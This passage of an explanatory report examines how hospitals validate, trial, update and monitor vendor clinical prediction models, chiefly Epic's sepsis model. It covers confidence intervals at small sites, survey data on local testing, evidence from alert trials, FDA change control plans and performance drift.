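The true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. If the vendor promised 70%, the hospital cannot tell whether the model meets that figure or detects only 50% of cases.

AUROC has the same problem. When patients without the condition far outnumber those with it, a standard approximation for the margin of error around an AUROC of *A* is

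1.96 × √((2*A*² ÷ (1 + *A*) − *A*²) ÷ *n*)

With *A* = 0.85 and *n* = 50, this comes to 0.07, so the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.92. The values for all four health systems that Wong and colleagues tested fall inside it, so the hospital could not tell whether its model performed as well as MetroHealth's or as poorly as Michigan's.

Real intervals are about this wide. Tuttle and colleagues had 54 sepsis cases among patients under 34, and their AUROC of 0.87 has an interval of 0.82 to 0.92. Large hospitals therefore face the same difficulty once they divide their patients into subgroups.

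Waiting for more cases narrows the margin of error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many cases. To measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points, the hospital would need about 370 cases, which would take more than three years to collect. By comparison, Epic replaced ESM v1 after about four years.

A small hospital can still measure false alarms accurately, because it has thousands of patients without sepsis. With 1,000 of them, roughly a month's worth, it could estimate a specificity of 88% to within 2 points, and so know how many alerts to expect. It can also detect very low sensitivity. If the model caught only 17 of 50 cases, about the share that ESM v1 caught at Michigan in 2021, the confidence interval would run from 21% to 47%, which rules out 60%. With only 20 or 30 missed cases, staff can also read every chart, which a large hospital with a thousand missed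 cases could not do. That is probably the best way to find a mapping fault.

### Sharing the work

Small hospitals can pool their results. Four of them with 50 cases each would cut the margin of error on sensitivity from 14 points to 7. They can do this without exchanging patient records. In the study by Wong and colleagues, each health system ran the analysis on its own data and shared only the results. If all the hospitals run the same version of the model and use the same definition of sepsis, each needs to share only a count of patients with and without sepsis at each score. After localisation, a score of 30 means something different at each site, so the hospitals can no longer combine these counts and can only compare their finished results.

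Pooling results across hospitals can also hide poor performance at small sites. Critical access hospitals supplied fewer than 2% of the sepsis cases in the Mass General Brigham study, so the model could have failed completely there without noticeably lowering the overall AUROC. The researchers reported those hospitals separately and found an AUROC of 0.89, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.92. A small hospital in a large system should ask for its own results, even if the interval is wide.

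Independent hospitals have no parent system to test AI models for them. Paige Nong, who studies hospitals' use of AI at the University of Minnesota, has pointed to the regional extension centres as an example to follow, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. These federally funded offices helped small practices and rural hospitals adopt electronic records. Richwine and colleagues suggest that a newer federal programme, the Rural Health Transformation Program, could help rural hospitals build the skills to use AI. Either approach could pay for a shared testing service, but nobody has published evidence that such a service works at scale.

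Validation software is further along. In May 2024 Epic released seismometer, a free, open-source validation tool. Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) reports that, by Epic's account, it automates data collection and mapping, the most time-consuming part of validation. It also provides a standard template and a dashboard that breaks down results by demographic group. Any health system can download it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*. Michigan Medicine, whose researchers published the damaging 2021 results, has used it to validate its sepsis model, according to This Week Health's *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models*.

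An obvious objection is that Epic supplies the tool for evaluating its own product. Open code partly addresses this, since anyone can check the calculations. But the main dispute about ESM v1 was over which scores to count. Its AUROC at Michigan was 0.87 or 0.47 depending on that choice, and both figures were calculated correctly. The tool's defaults therefore matter most, including the definition of sepsis, the time window, and whether scores after the first antibiotic order count. A busy hospital will probably leave those unchanged.

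If the tool and the model get their data through the same mapping, a fault in the mapping could affect both, and the report would look normal. A hospital can reasonably use the vendor's software to save time, as long as it sets the definition and the cut-off itself and checks a sample of charts by hand.

### How many hospitals do any of this

The national figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers and found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias, as Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports. For 2024, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two sets of figures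 are easy to misread as a large improvement in one year.

Most of the jump comes from a change in what the analysts counted. The higher figures include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models, while the lower ones are for hospitals that had tested most or all of them. Chang and colleagues give both measures for both years, as a share of hospitals with predictive AI in the record:

| Tested on local data | 2023 | 2024 |
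| --- | --- | --- |
| Any models, for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Most or all models, for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Any models, for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Most or all models, for bias | 44% | 57% |

The share of hospitals that do some testing hardly changed, but those that test became more thorough. Using the same survey, Everson and colleagues put the 2024 share that tested most or all models for accuracy at 66%, not 71%, probably because they also included hospitals whose models run outside the electronic health record. By their count, about a third of the hospitals that used predictive models did no accuracy testing, bias testing or monitoring for most of them.

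These figures probably overstate how many hospitals follow a procedure like the one above. The question covers any evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could truthfully say yes if its parent system had tested the model mostly on other hospitals' patients. An AUROC that included scores from after treatment would also count. In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy testing, although the association asks the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT to respond.

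The improvement went almost entirely to hospitals that already had more resources. These are the shares that tested most or all of their models for accuracy:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of a multihospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% |
| Not critical access | 63% | 74% |
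| On Epic | 69% | 80% |
| On another vendor's record | 53% | 52% |

The gap between system hospitals and independent ones grew from 22 to 35 percentage points. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so their small decline may be due to chance, but there is no sign that they are catching up. For bias, 62% of system hospitals tested most or all of their models, compared with 31% of independent ones.

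Nong and colleagues found that hospitals which built their own models were more likely to test locally, and they suggest that building and testing models need similar skills. Hospitals that relied on their EHR vendor's models tested less. The high rate of testing among hospitals on Epic is consistent with this, because more than half of them also build their own models. According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals were most likely to test if they used models to predict inpatients' risks, and less likely if they used them for outpatient follow-up or billing.

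Hospitals face growing outside pressure to test their models. HIT Consultant reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI, with standards that include validation. A hospital without a data scientist will find such a standard hard to meet.

The latest national figures on local testing date from the middle of 2024. Richwine and colleagues published the 2025 survey results in October 2026, but these cover adoption, not evaluation. The American Hospital Association (2026) has put the question about local testing back into its latest questionnaire, with a matching one for generative AI. The association also asks, for the first time in these surveys, whether hospitals have information on how their models were developed and tested, and whether they routinely use a sepsis algorithm. The results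 are not out yet.

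## Do patients fare better when such a model is in use?

Local validation measures how well a model ranks a hospital's patients, but not whether those patients will do better once staff see the alerts. Few researchers have measured that effect. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review of sepsis alerts in emergency care, examined treatment or outcomes as well as accuracy.

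An alert helps a patient only if it arrives before the doctor suspects sepsis, somebody acts on it, and acting sooner improves the outcome. In a hypothetical hospital that treats 1,000 patients with sepsis, the model flags 600 of them before the sepsis begins. Doctors already suspect sepsis in half of those, which leaves 300. Staff act promptly on 40% of the alerts, so 120 patients get treatment sooner. If earlier treatment saves one in 30 of them, the model prevents four deaths. A better model that flagged 700 patients would prevent between four and five deaths. If staff acted on 80% of the original model's alerts, they would prevent eight.

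*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) treats a model and the workflow around it as a single package. Ten of the 15 nursing-related studies it reviews tested such a package. Some reported fewer deaths or emergencies, but several of the controlled estimates showed no effect or were too imprecise to interpret.

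### A randomised test of Epic's alert

ESM v1 did badly in most outside tests of accuracy, but it has a randomised study in its favour. Between August and December 2019, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*) randomly assigned adults in the main emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland to standard care alone or to standard care plus a sepsis flag in the record and an automatic message to the department's pharmacist. The hospital silenced the alerts for the control group, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*.

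Among the study's 598 patients, those in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. Doctors did not give more antibiotics or fluids to the alert group. The differences in deaths (p = 0.086) and length of stay (p = 0.124) were not statistically significant, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe.

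Random assignment makes this trial better evidence than most, but it took place in one emergency department, and the pharmacist's message may have mattered as much as the flag. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the workflow was so effective that the trial ended early and the hospital turned the flags on for everyone. Trials stopped early for good results tend to overstate the benefit, because they are more likely to stop when chance has pushed the results up.

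A more accurate model does not necessarily save more time in getting antibiotics to patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises groups of patients instead of individuals, of a sepsis alert at a Thai hospital. The model behind the alert had an AUROC of 0.93. The share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. MetroHealth saved 42 minutes with a less accurate model, probably because its usual care was much slower.

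### The deterioration index

A hospital can also get evidence of an alert's effect without randomising patients, by comparing those whose scores peak just above the alert threshold with those whose scores peak just below it. The two groups are much alike, but only the first group's scores set off an alert. If outcomes jump at the threshold, the alert is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

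*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index, Epic's model for predicting a decline on the ward, in four general medicine units at Stanford's hospital. Among 963 patients near the alert threshold, the alert and a joint response by nurses and doctors cut the risk of a rapid response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The result applies only to patients near the threshold.

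The largest reported benefit for this model comes from RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey health system. When a patient's score passes 60, the software messages the phones of the rapid response team, unless the patient is already in intensive care, is receiving comfort care, or has had a similar alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). The results, published in NEJM AI, cover 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The share of these patients who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the alerts went live, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

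An 18% fall in the odds of death means a smaller fall in the death rate. If the rate starts at 23.1%, it drops to about 19.8%, which is 3.3 points lower, or 14% fewer deaths. The raw fall was 4.5 points, so adjusting for differences between patients before and after removed about a quarter of it. Adjustment can account only for differences that were recorded.

Another reason for caution is that the study compares the periods before and after the change without control hospitals. The system was also still moving its hospitals onto Epic, and Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* says it expected to finish in October 2024, well after work on the index began. New software changes how nurses chart, and the score depends on what they chart. If more frequent charting pushed some less sick patients' scores past 60, the death rate among "high-risk"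 patients would fall even if no more patients survived.

The size of the effect is also surprising. Rapid response calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, about 12 more per 100 patients, and there were 3.3 fewer deaths per 100. If the extra calls explained the whole reduction, about one in four would have had to save a life. But part of the reduction may have come from earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway.

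Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". If so, a simpler score might have worked as well. In a comparison of six warning scores over 362,926 encounters, Epic's index had an AUROC of 0.81, while the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a points system that needs no machine learning, had one of 0.83.

Researchers at Stanford counted fewer response-team calls as a benefit, while RWJBarnabas counted more calls as a sign that its system was working, so deaths are a better outcome to compare.

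### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

When a hospital compares the year before an alert with the year after, it credits the alert with everything else that changed, such as new staff, a milder flu season or a campaign on sepsis. Sepsis adds another problem, because an alert can change which patients get the diagnosis. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* gives enough figures to see how much this could matter:

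| | Before the alert | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 | 1,114 |
| Deaths within 30 days among those cases | 45 | 52 |
| Deaths per 100 sepsis cases | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Deaths per 100,000 visits | 16.8 | 15.7 |

Deaths per sepsis case fell by 23%, but deaths per visit fell by only 6%, because sepsis diagnoses became 22% more common. Either more children had sepsis, or the alert led doctors to recognise milder cases they would have missed. If the extra cases were milder, much of the apparent fall in mortality comes from adding children who were unlikely to die. The fall in deaths per case was not statistically significant. Children got their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner, and antibiotics perhaps ten minutes sooner.

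*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports a much bigger effect for Epic's sepsis model at one health system. The researchers trained models on patients from before the launch to estimate what would have happened without the sepsis model. After the launch, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%. That is a third fewer deaths among all inpatients, most of whom never had sepsis. Faster sepsis treatment could not plausibly achieve so large a reduction.

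The study probably counted patients differently before and after the launch, which could be another explanation. It includes about 195 encounters a day before the launch and 111 a day after it, and a health system's patient numbers do not normally fall by two-fifths overnight. The later period also ran only from late August to December, so it missed the worst of the winter.

The evidence for COMPOSER, a sepsis model that the University of California San Diego built and runs through alerts in Epic, has the same weakness. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* covers 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows*, give its result as a 1.9 percentage point fall in the death rate, a relative fall of 17%. The study compared 145 days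 with the alert to 705 days without it, which began in January 2021, during the pandemic.

### TREWS

People often cite the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, as proof that a sepsis model can save lives. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on its alerts. TREWS asks clinicians to evaluate each alert and confirm whether they suspect sepsis, and they confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) contrasts Epic's model with TREWS and attributes much of TREWS's success to designing it with clinicians from the start.

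The study, which Mirugwe calls a trial, was a cohort study in which alerts were live for every patient. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. It flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics, and the researchers compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert was not. Doctors probably confirm alerts faster when the signs are clear, and patients with vague symptoms may be more likely to die whatever the software does. A busy ward may also be slow both to confirm alerts and to give other care. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but no adjustment captures all of these differences.

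Even a perfect adjustment would measure the value of responding to an alert quickly, not the value of having the system, because doctors would still have found many of these patients without it. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared a commercial version in April 2026 by judging it substantially equivalent to an existing device (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). That route does not require proof that the device reduces deaths.

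### What false alerts cost

Staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore all alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. At two Duke hospitals, an alert based on NEWS fired 175,357 times, about four times per patient, and some patients set it off more than 100 times in a day. Amusa and colleagues report that nurses ignored 86% of the alerts and the system had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Other studies in their review found that staff overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Mirugwe cites one major health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. COMPOSER produced about 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly.

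Staff can also believe an alert but lack the time to act on it. Duke used Epic's readmission model to list patients for case managers, who could intervene for only about a quarter of those it flagged.

The risk of unneeded treatment is harder to measure. MetroHealth saw no rise in antibiotic use, but the larger SCREEN trial, summarised by Critical Care Reviews, found signs of harm. It tested a simple rule on 60,055 ward admissions at five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The rule raised an alert when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. On wards where staff could see the alerts, the odds of a new *C. difficile* infection were 30% higher after adjustment, and the odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20% higher. However, new drug-resistant infections were slightly less common on those wards.

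COVID-19 makes these results harder to interpret, because it accounted for 11.8% of admissions to wards with visible alerts and 5.2% of admissions to the others, and severe cases can damage the kidneys. The trial's main finding, a 15% lower adjusted risk of death, also depends on adjusting for the pandemic, so if COVID-19 is a reason to doubt the harms, it is also a reason to doubt the benefit.

### A fair trial on a shared platform

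SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design, in which wards switch to the alert in random order until all of them have it. The alerts ran silently on wards that had not yet switched. Unadjusted death rates were 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. An invented example shows how an effective alert could produce nearly equal rates. Suppose deaths are rising for unrelated reasons, from 25 per 1,000 patients to 30 and then 35, and the alert prevents a fifth of them. Each cell gives the deaths among 1,000 patients.

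| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wards A | 25 (silent) | 24 (visible) | 28 (visible) |
| Wards B | 25 (silent) | 30 (silent) | 28 (visible) |

There are 80 deaths among the 3,000 patients with visible alerts and the same number among the 3,000 with silent ones. These totals obscure the effect of visible alerts because most of those alerts came late, when more patients were dying. Only months 4–6 allow a fair comparison, with 24 deaths among patients with visible alerts and 30 among those with silent ones. Statistical adjustment recovers this difference by comparing wards in the same period, but it can be wrong if a shock such as a pandemic hits some wards harder than others.

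A vendor could run the same design across its customers with little new software, because the alert rule is separate from the model. Every site would first run the model silently, and the vendor would then switch on alerts site by site in random order. The sites would need to agree in advance on which model version to use, who responds to alerts, and which outcomes to measure. They should count deaths among all patients whose score crosses the alert threshold, whether or not staff saw the score, so that changes in diagnosis cannot alter the comparison. They should also record antibiotic use, *C. difficile* infections and the number of alerts per nurse.

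The number of patients needed depends mostly on how big an effect the trial should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the death rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

San Diego's figures imply that about 11.2% of its sepsis patients died before the alert was introduced. A trial would need about 4,000 sepsis patients in each group to detect a fall of 1.9 percentage points from that rate. It would need about 96,000 in each group to detect four fewer deaths per 1,000, as in the example at the start. Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals see about 12,700 sepsis cases a year, so the larger trial would need all the cases from about 15 systems of that size for a year. It would need more patients if it randomised hospitals instead of patients. No single health system could run a trial that large,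 but a vendor whose model is used in hundreds of hospitals might.

Epic could also compare how the two ESM versions affect patients by randomly assigning upgrade dates to any customers still on v1 that agree to take part. Accuracy studies cannot make this comparison.

NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of a hospital warning system whose model learns from nurses' charting. The trial randomised 74 units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the alerts and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Amusa and colleagues list a stepped-wedge trial of a digital warning score that found no change in deaths or length of stay.

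The University of Maryland's hospitals began a trial of two risk scores in February 2026, according to the listing on Syfrah (2025). Units will get a sepsis score, a deterioration score, both or neither, and the researchers aim to enrol 150,000 patients at eight hospitals. The main outcome is how soon staff measure vital signs after a score rises, so a good result would show that staff noticed the score but not that patients benefited.

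Hospitals that use a vendor's model and do not want to switch it off could each apply the method used at Stanford and pool their results. Each site has a threshold and a store of past scores, and together they would have far more patients near a threshold than Stanford's 963.

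## Who controls updates, and who notices when the model gets worse?

A trial or local validation measures one version of a model, with one threshold and one set of inputs. Most clinical models are static, so their parameters stay the same until somebody replaces them. The installation around them keeps changing, however, sometimes because a vendor or hospital decides to change it and sometimes without anyone making a decision.

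| What changes | Who decides | Who needs to know | What to retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor releases a new version | Vendor decides the content, health system usually decides when to install it | Every site, and every clinician who sees the score | Input mapping, accuracy, warning time and threshold |
| A site retrains the model on newer records | Health system | Clinicians and the vendor's support staff | Accuracy and threshold, because each score now means something different |
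| A site changes the threshold or who gets the alert | Health system, sometimes one department | Everyone who responds to alerts | Workload, missed cases and response times |
| Patients, tests or charting habits change | Nobody | Whoever monitors the model, if anyone does | Inputs and accuracy, at regular intervals |

A new threshold is the easiest change to test, because staff can apply it to stored scores and count the alerts and missed cases. But if alerts go to a ward nurse instead of the rapid response team, stored scores cannot show whether the nurse will respond as fast.

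A new version needs the most work, partly because the alert threshold is set separately from the model. Epic recommended thresholds of 5 to 8 for ESM v1. At Mass General Brigham, ESM v2 flagged 21% of encounters at a threshold of 9, so a hospital that installed ESM v2 and left its threshold at 6 could expect it to flag an even larger share. Clinicians used to treating a score of 8 as worrying would also have to learn what the new scores mean.

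### Old versions stay in use

Epic released ESM v2 in August 2022. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied switched their alerts to it between August 2023 and November 2024, 12 to 27 months later. All four have researchers who specialise in such models. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still ran ESM v1. By Epic's counts, the number using ESM v2 had risen by 17 in the previous three months. Even if all 17 had moved from ESM v1, the remaining organisations would take about another year and a half to switch at that pace.

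If Epic had switched every customer to ESM v2 on a fixed date, many hospitals would have received an unpredicted number of alerts, because each site needs its own threshold. A fixed date would, however, have retired a faulty version on a known day and left Epic with only one version to maintain.

The best reason to let hospitals decide whether to update is that each can keep the model it has tested, but many hospitals do not test. A hospital that has never tested its sepsis model would lose no local evidence by updating, and staying on ESM v1 leaves it with an older model that has well-known faults.

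A vendor could instead announce an end date for the old version, perhaps 18 months ahead, and help every site run the new one silently until then. Hospitals that wanted to test the new version would have time, and the rest would at least move to the better model with a threshold calculated from their own patients. The vendor could not do this alone, because local staff would still have to map the inputs. Simple bug fixes should go out much faster, since no hospital benefits from keeping software that misreads a laboratory result.

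### Fifty features at once

Hospitals increasingly have to make this choice for dozens of tools at once. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, decided in September 2026 to hold off on 50 of Epic's AI features and introduce them gradually with clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Inspira Health in New Jersey started more than 50 of Epic's AI tools and predictive models on the day it moved to Epic (Becker's Hospital Review, *Inspira launches Epic EHR with 50 AI suite tools*). Penn State Health signed up for the whole suite and has been weighing which tools to start on the first day and which to delay (Becker's Hospital Review, *Health systems begin activating Epic's new features*).

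None of the three has published results, so it is too early to say whose patients did better. The time needed for testing is a reason to be selective. Mass General Brigham's silent test of one sepsis model took five and a half months. At that pace, Memorial would need about four and a half years to test its 50 features five at a time. Many of the features in such suites draft or translate text and need a different, probably shorter test, but a hospital with a small informatics team will still have to choose a few tools to test properly and leave the others switched off.

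### Moving safely from one version to the next

Before an upgrade, the hospital should have a record of what is running now. Ngwu recommends that the hospital keep its own log of versions and changes, separate from the vendor's, and name one person who is accountable for the model. The log should include the threshold, the input mapping and the dates of the training data, because without these details nobody can later work out why the model missed a particular patient. Stanford's DEPLOYR also saves the inputs, time and result of every prediction, so staff could run an old case through a new version.

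The vendor then needs to give hospitals enough notice to do a silent run. Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals see about 35 sepsis cases a day, enough to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in under two weeks. A small hospital would need years to do the same, so results from similar sites would help it more than a longer notice period.

During the silent run, the old version raises the alerts while the new one scores the same patients without showing staff the results. Wong and colleagues did the reverse, keeping ESM v1 running silently after ESM v2 took over the alerts. Neither arrangement gives a perfectly fair comparison, because the active version's alerts can change the patient outcomes used to judge both versions. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, it is counted as a false alarm for the active version, but the silent version is marked down only if it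 flagged the same patient.

A vendor can also release a new version to a few hospitals first. This catches common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a fault appears only at the 5% of hospitals that use a certain laboratory system. If the vendor starts with 10 randomly chosen hospitals, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 hospitals, it is about 92%.

If the new version does badly, the hospital needs to be able to return to the old one. The vendor has to keep the old version available, and the hospital has to restore the old alert rule too, because ESM v1 with a threshold of 25 would catch very few cases.

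Some faults require switching the alert off, and someone must have the authority to do that at any hour. Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the software for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to restart. Different people may need to make them, and the article suggests drills to test the plan. A hospital that suspends a sepsis alert also needs a fallback, such as a nurse's checklist, because staff may be watching for sepsis less carefully than they did before the alert was introduced.

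### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices, and a company that significantly changes an authorised device may have to apply again. That is awkward for a model that needs regular retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the company describe future updates in its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release those updates without applying again. The FDA sets out the rules in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

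A predetermined change control plan covers the changes a company intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Companies can include one in an application through any of the three main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). These are premarket approval for the riskiest devices, 510(k) clearance for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the De Novo route for new kinds of device with lower risk. Some changes still need a new application. The maker of a sepsis alert for adults might plan to retrain it every year with the same inputs, and to release the result only if it reached a set level of accuracy. Extending the alert to children would probably fall outside that plan.

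*AEGIS* (2026) shows how such a test could work, using a sepsis model and public data. At each of 11 assessments, the system tested the model on the same 4,067 patients, whom the developers had kept out of training. It was set to reject a version if sensitivity fell below 65%, and to send it to clinicians for review if sensitivity fell below 66% or specificity below 60%. The gap between review and rejection is only one percentage point of sensitivity, or about three patients if 7% of the test set had sepsis. A fixed test set also goes out of date as the hospital's patients change, and results on it cannot show that this has happened.

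These plans apply only to software that goes through the FDA. The commercial version of TREWS did, and its clearance in April 2026 was the first for an AI-based early warning system for sepsis. Epic had released both versions of its model years earlier without clearance, so no such plan governed the move from ESM v1 to ESM v2. Even for an authorised device, a plan covers changes the company makes, not a new laboratory analyser at one hospital. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) similarly argues that the plans suit planned and limited changes better than shifts that emerge in use.

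Other countries are considering the same approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance on change control plans for software, intended to bring national rules closer together, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

### Drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time as patients, practice or data change. Corbin and colleagues list three causes, each of which can affect a sepsis model. The inputs can change, for example when a nearby hospital closes and older patients start to arrive (covariate shift). The condition can become more or less common, as sepsis might in a bad winter for flu (label shift). The relationship between the inputs and the condition can also change (concept shift). For example, if a hospital starts ordering a lactate test for every emergency patient, the test is no longer a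 sign that a doctor is worried, and a model that learned to rely on that sign would be misled.

A hospital can detect a change in the inputs within days by tracking averages, as DEPLOYR's dashboard does. To detect concept shift, the hospital needs to know which patients had the predicted outcome. DEPLOYR has small programs that wait for the outcome and match it to the stored prediction, which takes at least a month for a 30-day readmission model. For sepsis, somebody has to keep applying the same definition of sepsis to the records.

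Most companies do not appear to plan how they will monitor their models after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found such a plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools. *SMART* (2026), a proposed format for documenting clinical models, includes an example plan in which staff review calibration and AUROC every quarter and revalidate the model if AUROC falls below 0.72.

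That rule would be hard to use at a critical access hospital, which sees about 27 sepsis cases a quarter. With so few cases, a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of 0.10 either way, and its measured AUROC would fall below 0.72 by chance about once every four years. If the true AUROC dropped to 0.75, the rule would detect the drop in fewer than a third of quarters.

### A helpful alert can look like a failing model

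Even perfect record-keeping leaves a problem that a silent run avoids, because an alert that prevents sepsis goes down as a false alarm.

The table of 1,000 Boston patients shows how far this can distort the figures. Without alerts, 33 patients developed sepsis, and the model flagged 20 of them, along with 120 others. Suppose staff see the alerts and prevent sepsis in six of the 20.

| | Alerts hidden | Alerts prevent six cases |
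| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who develop sepsis | 33 | 27 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 20 | 14 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 13 | 13 |
| All patients flagged | 140 | 140 |
| Measured sensitivity | 61% | 52% |
| Measured PPV | 14% | 10% |

The model is identical in both columns. A hospital that looked only at the last two rows might switch off an alert that was preventing sepsis. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value in relative terms, and measured PPV was about 65% below.

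They propose adding the prevented cases back. Nobody can count those cases directly, but a hospital can estimate them from how many more patients get early treatment and how well the treatment works. Say that 10% of patients got early treatment before the alert and 16% do now, and that early treatment lowers a patient's risk of sepsis by 10 percentage points. The alert then prevents 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006 cases per patient, or six per 1,000. With their formula in simplified form, the corrected sensitivity is

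1 − missed cases ÷ (observed cases + prevented cases) = 1 − 13 ÷ (27 + 6) = 0.61

which matches the figure with the alerts hidden. The answer depends on the assumed effect of treatment. If early treatment lowered the risk by only 5 points, the alert would prevent three cases and the corrected sensitivity would be 57%. Estimating that effect is difficult, because doctors treat sicker patients sooner and the record does not capture everything they notice.

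The method does not yet work for a sepsis score. It handles one prediction per patient, while Epic's model produces one every 15 minutes, and it assumes that clinicians learn about the prediction only through an alert, while many hospitals also show scores in a patient list. The simulations also leave out the opposite effect, in which the orders that follow an alert help a patient qualify as a Sepsis-3 case and make the model look better. A hospital therefore cannot be sure whether its figures overstate or understate the model's performance.

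Ansari and colleagues also consider simpler remedies. A hospital could get a clear measure of accuracy by hiding the alerts for randomly chosen patients, but this may put those patients at risk once clinicians rely on the alerts. Another option is to track patients' outcomes instead of accuracy, but outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Adding treatment as a model input can make matters worse, because treated patients tend to be sicker and the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

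*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows mathematically that a model can harm patients and still rank them well after launch, so a steady AUROC is not reassuring by itself. For example, if doctors offer less treatment to intensive care patients whom a model predicts will die, more of those patients may die, making the predictions look correct. The paper also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is not useful for deciding on treatment, because useful decisions would have changed the outcomes.

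Retraining can also build the distortion into the next model. After a few years of successful alerts, a hospital's records contain many patients with worrying signs who never developed sepsis because clinicians treated them. A model trained on those records may learn that the signs are harmless. Hospitals could retrain on data from before the alerts started, but those data become more outdated every year.

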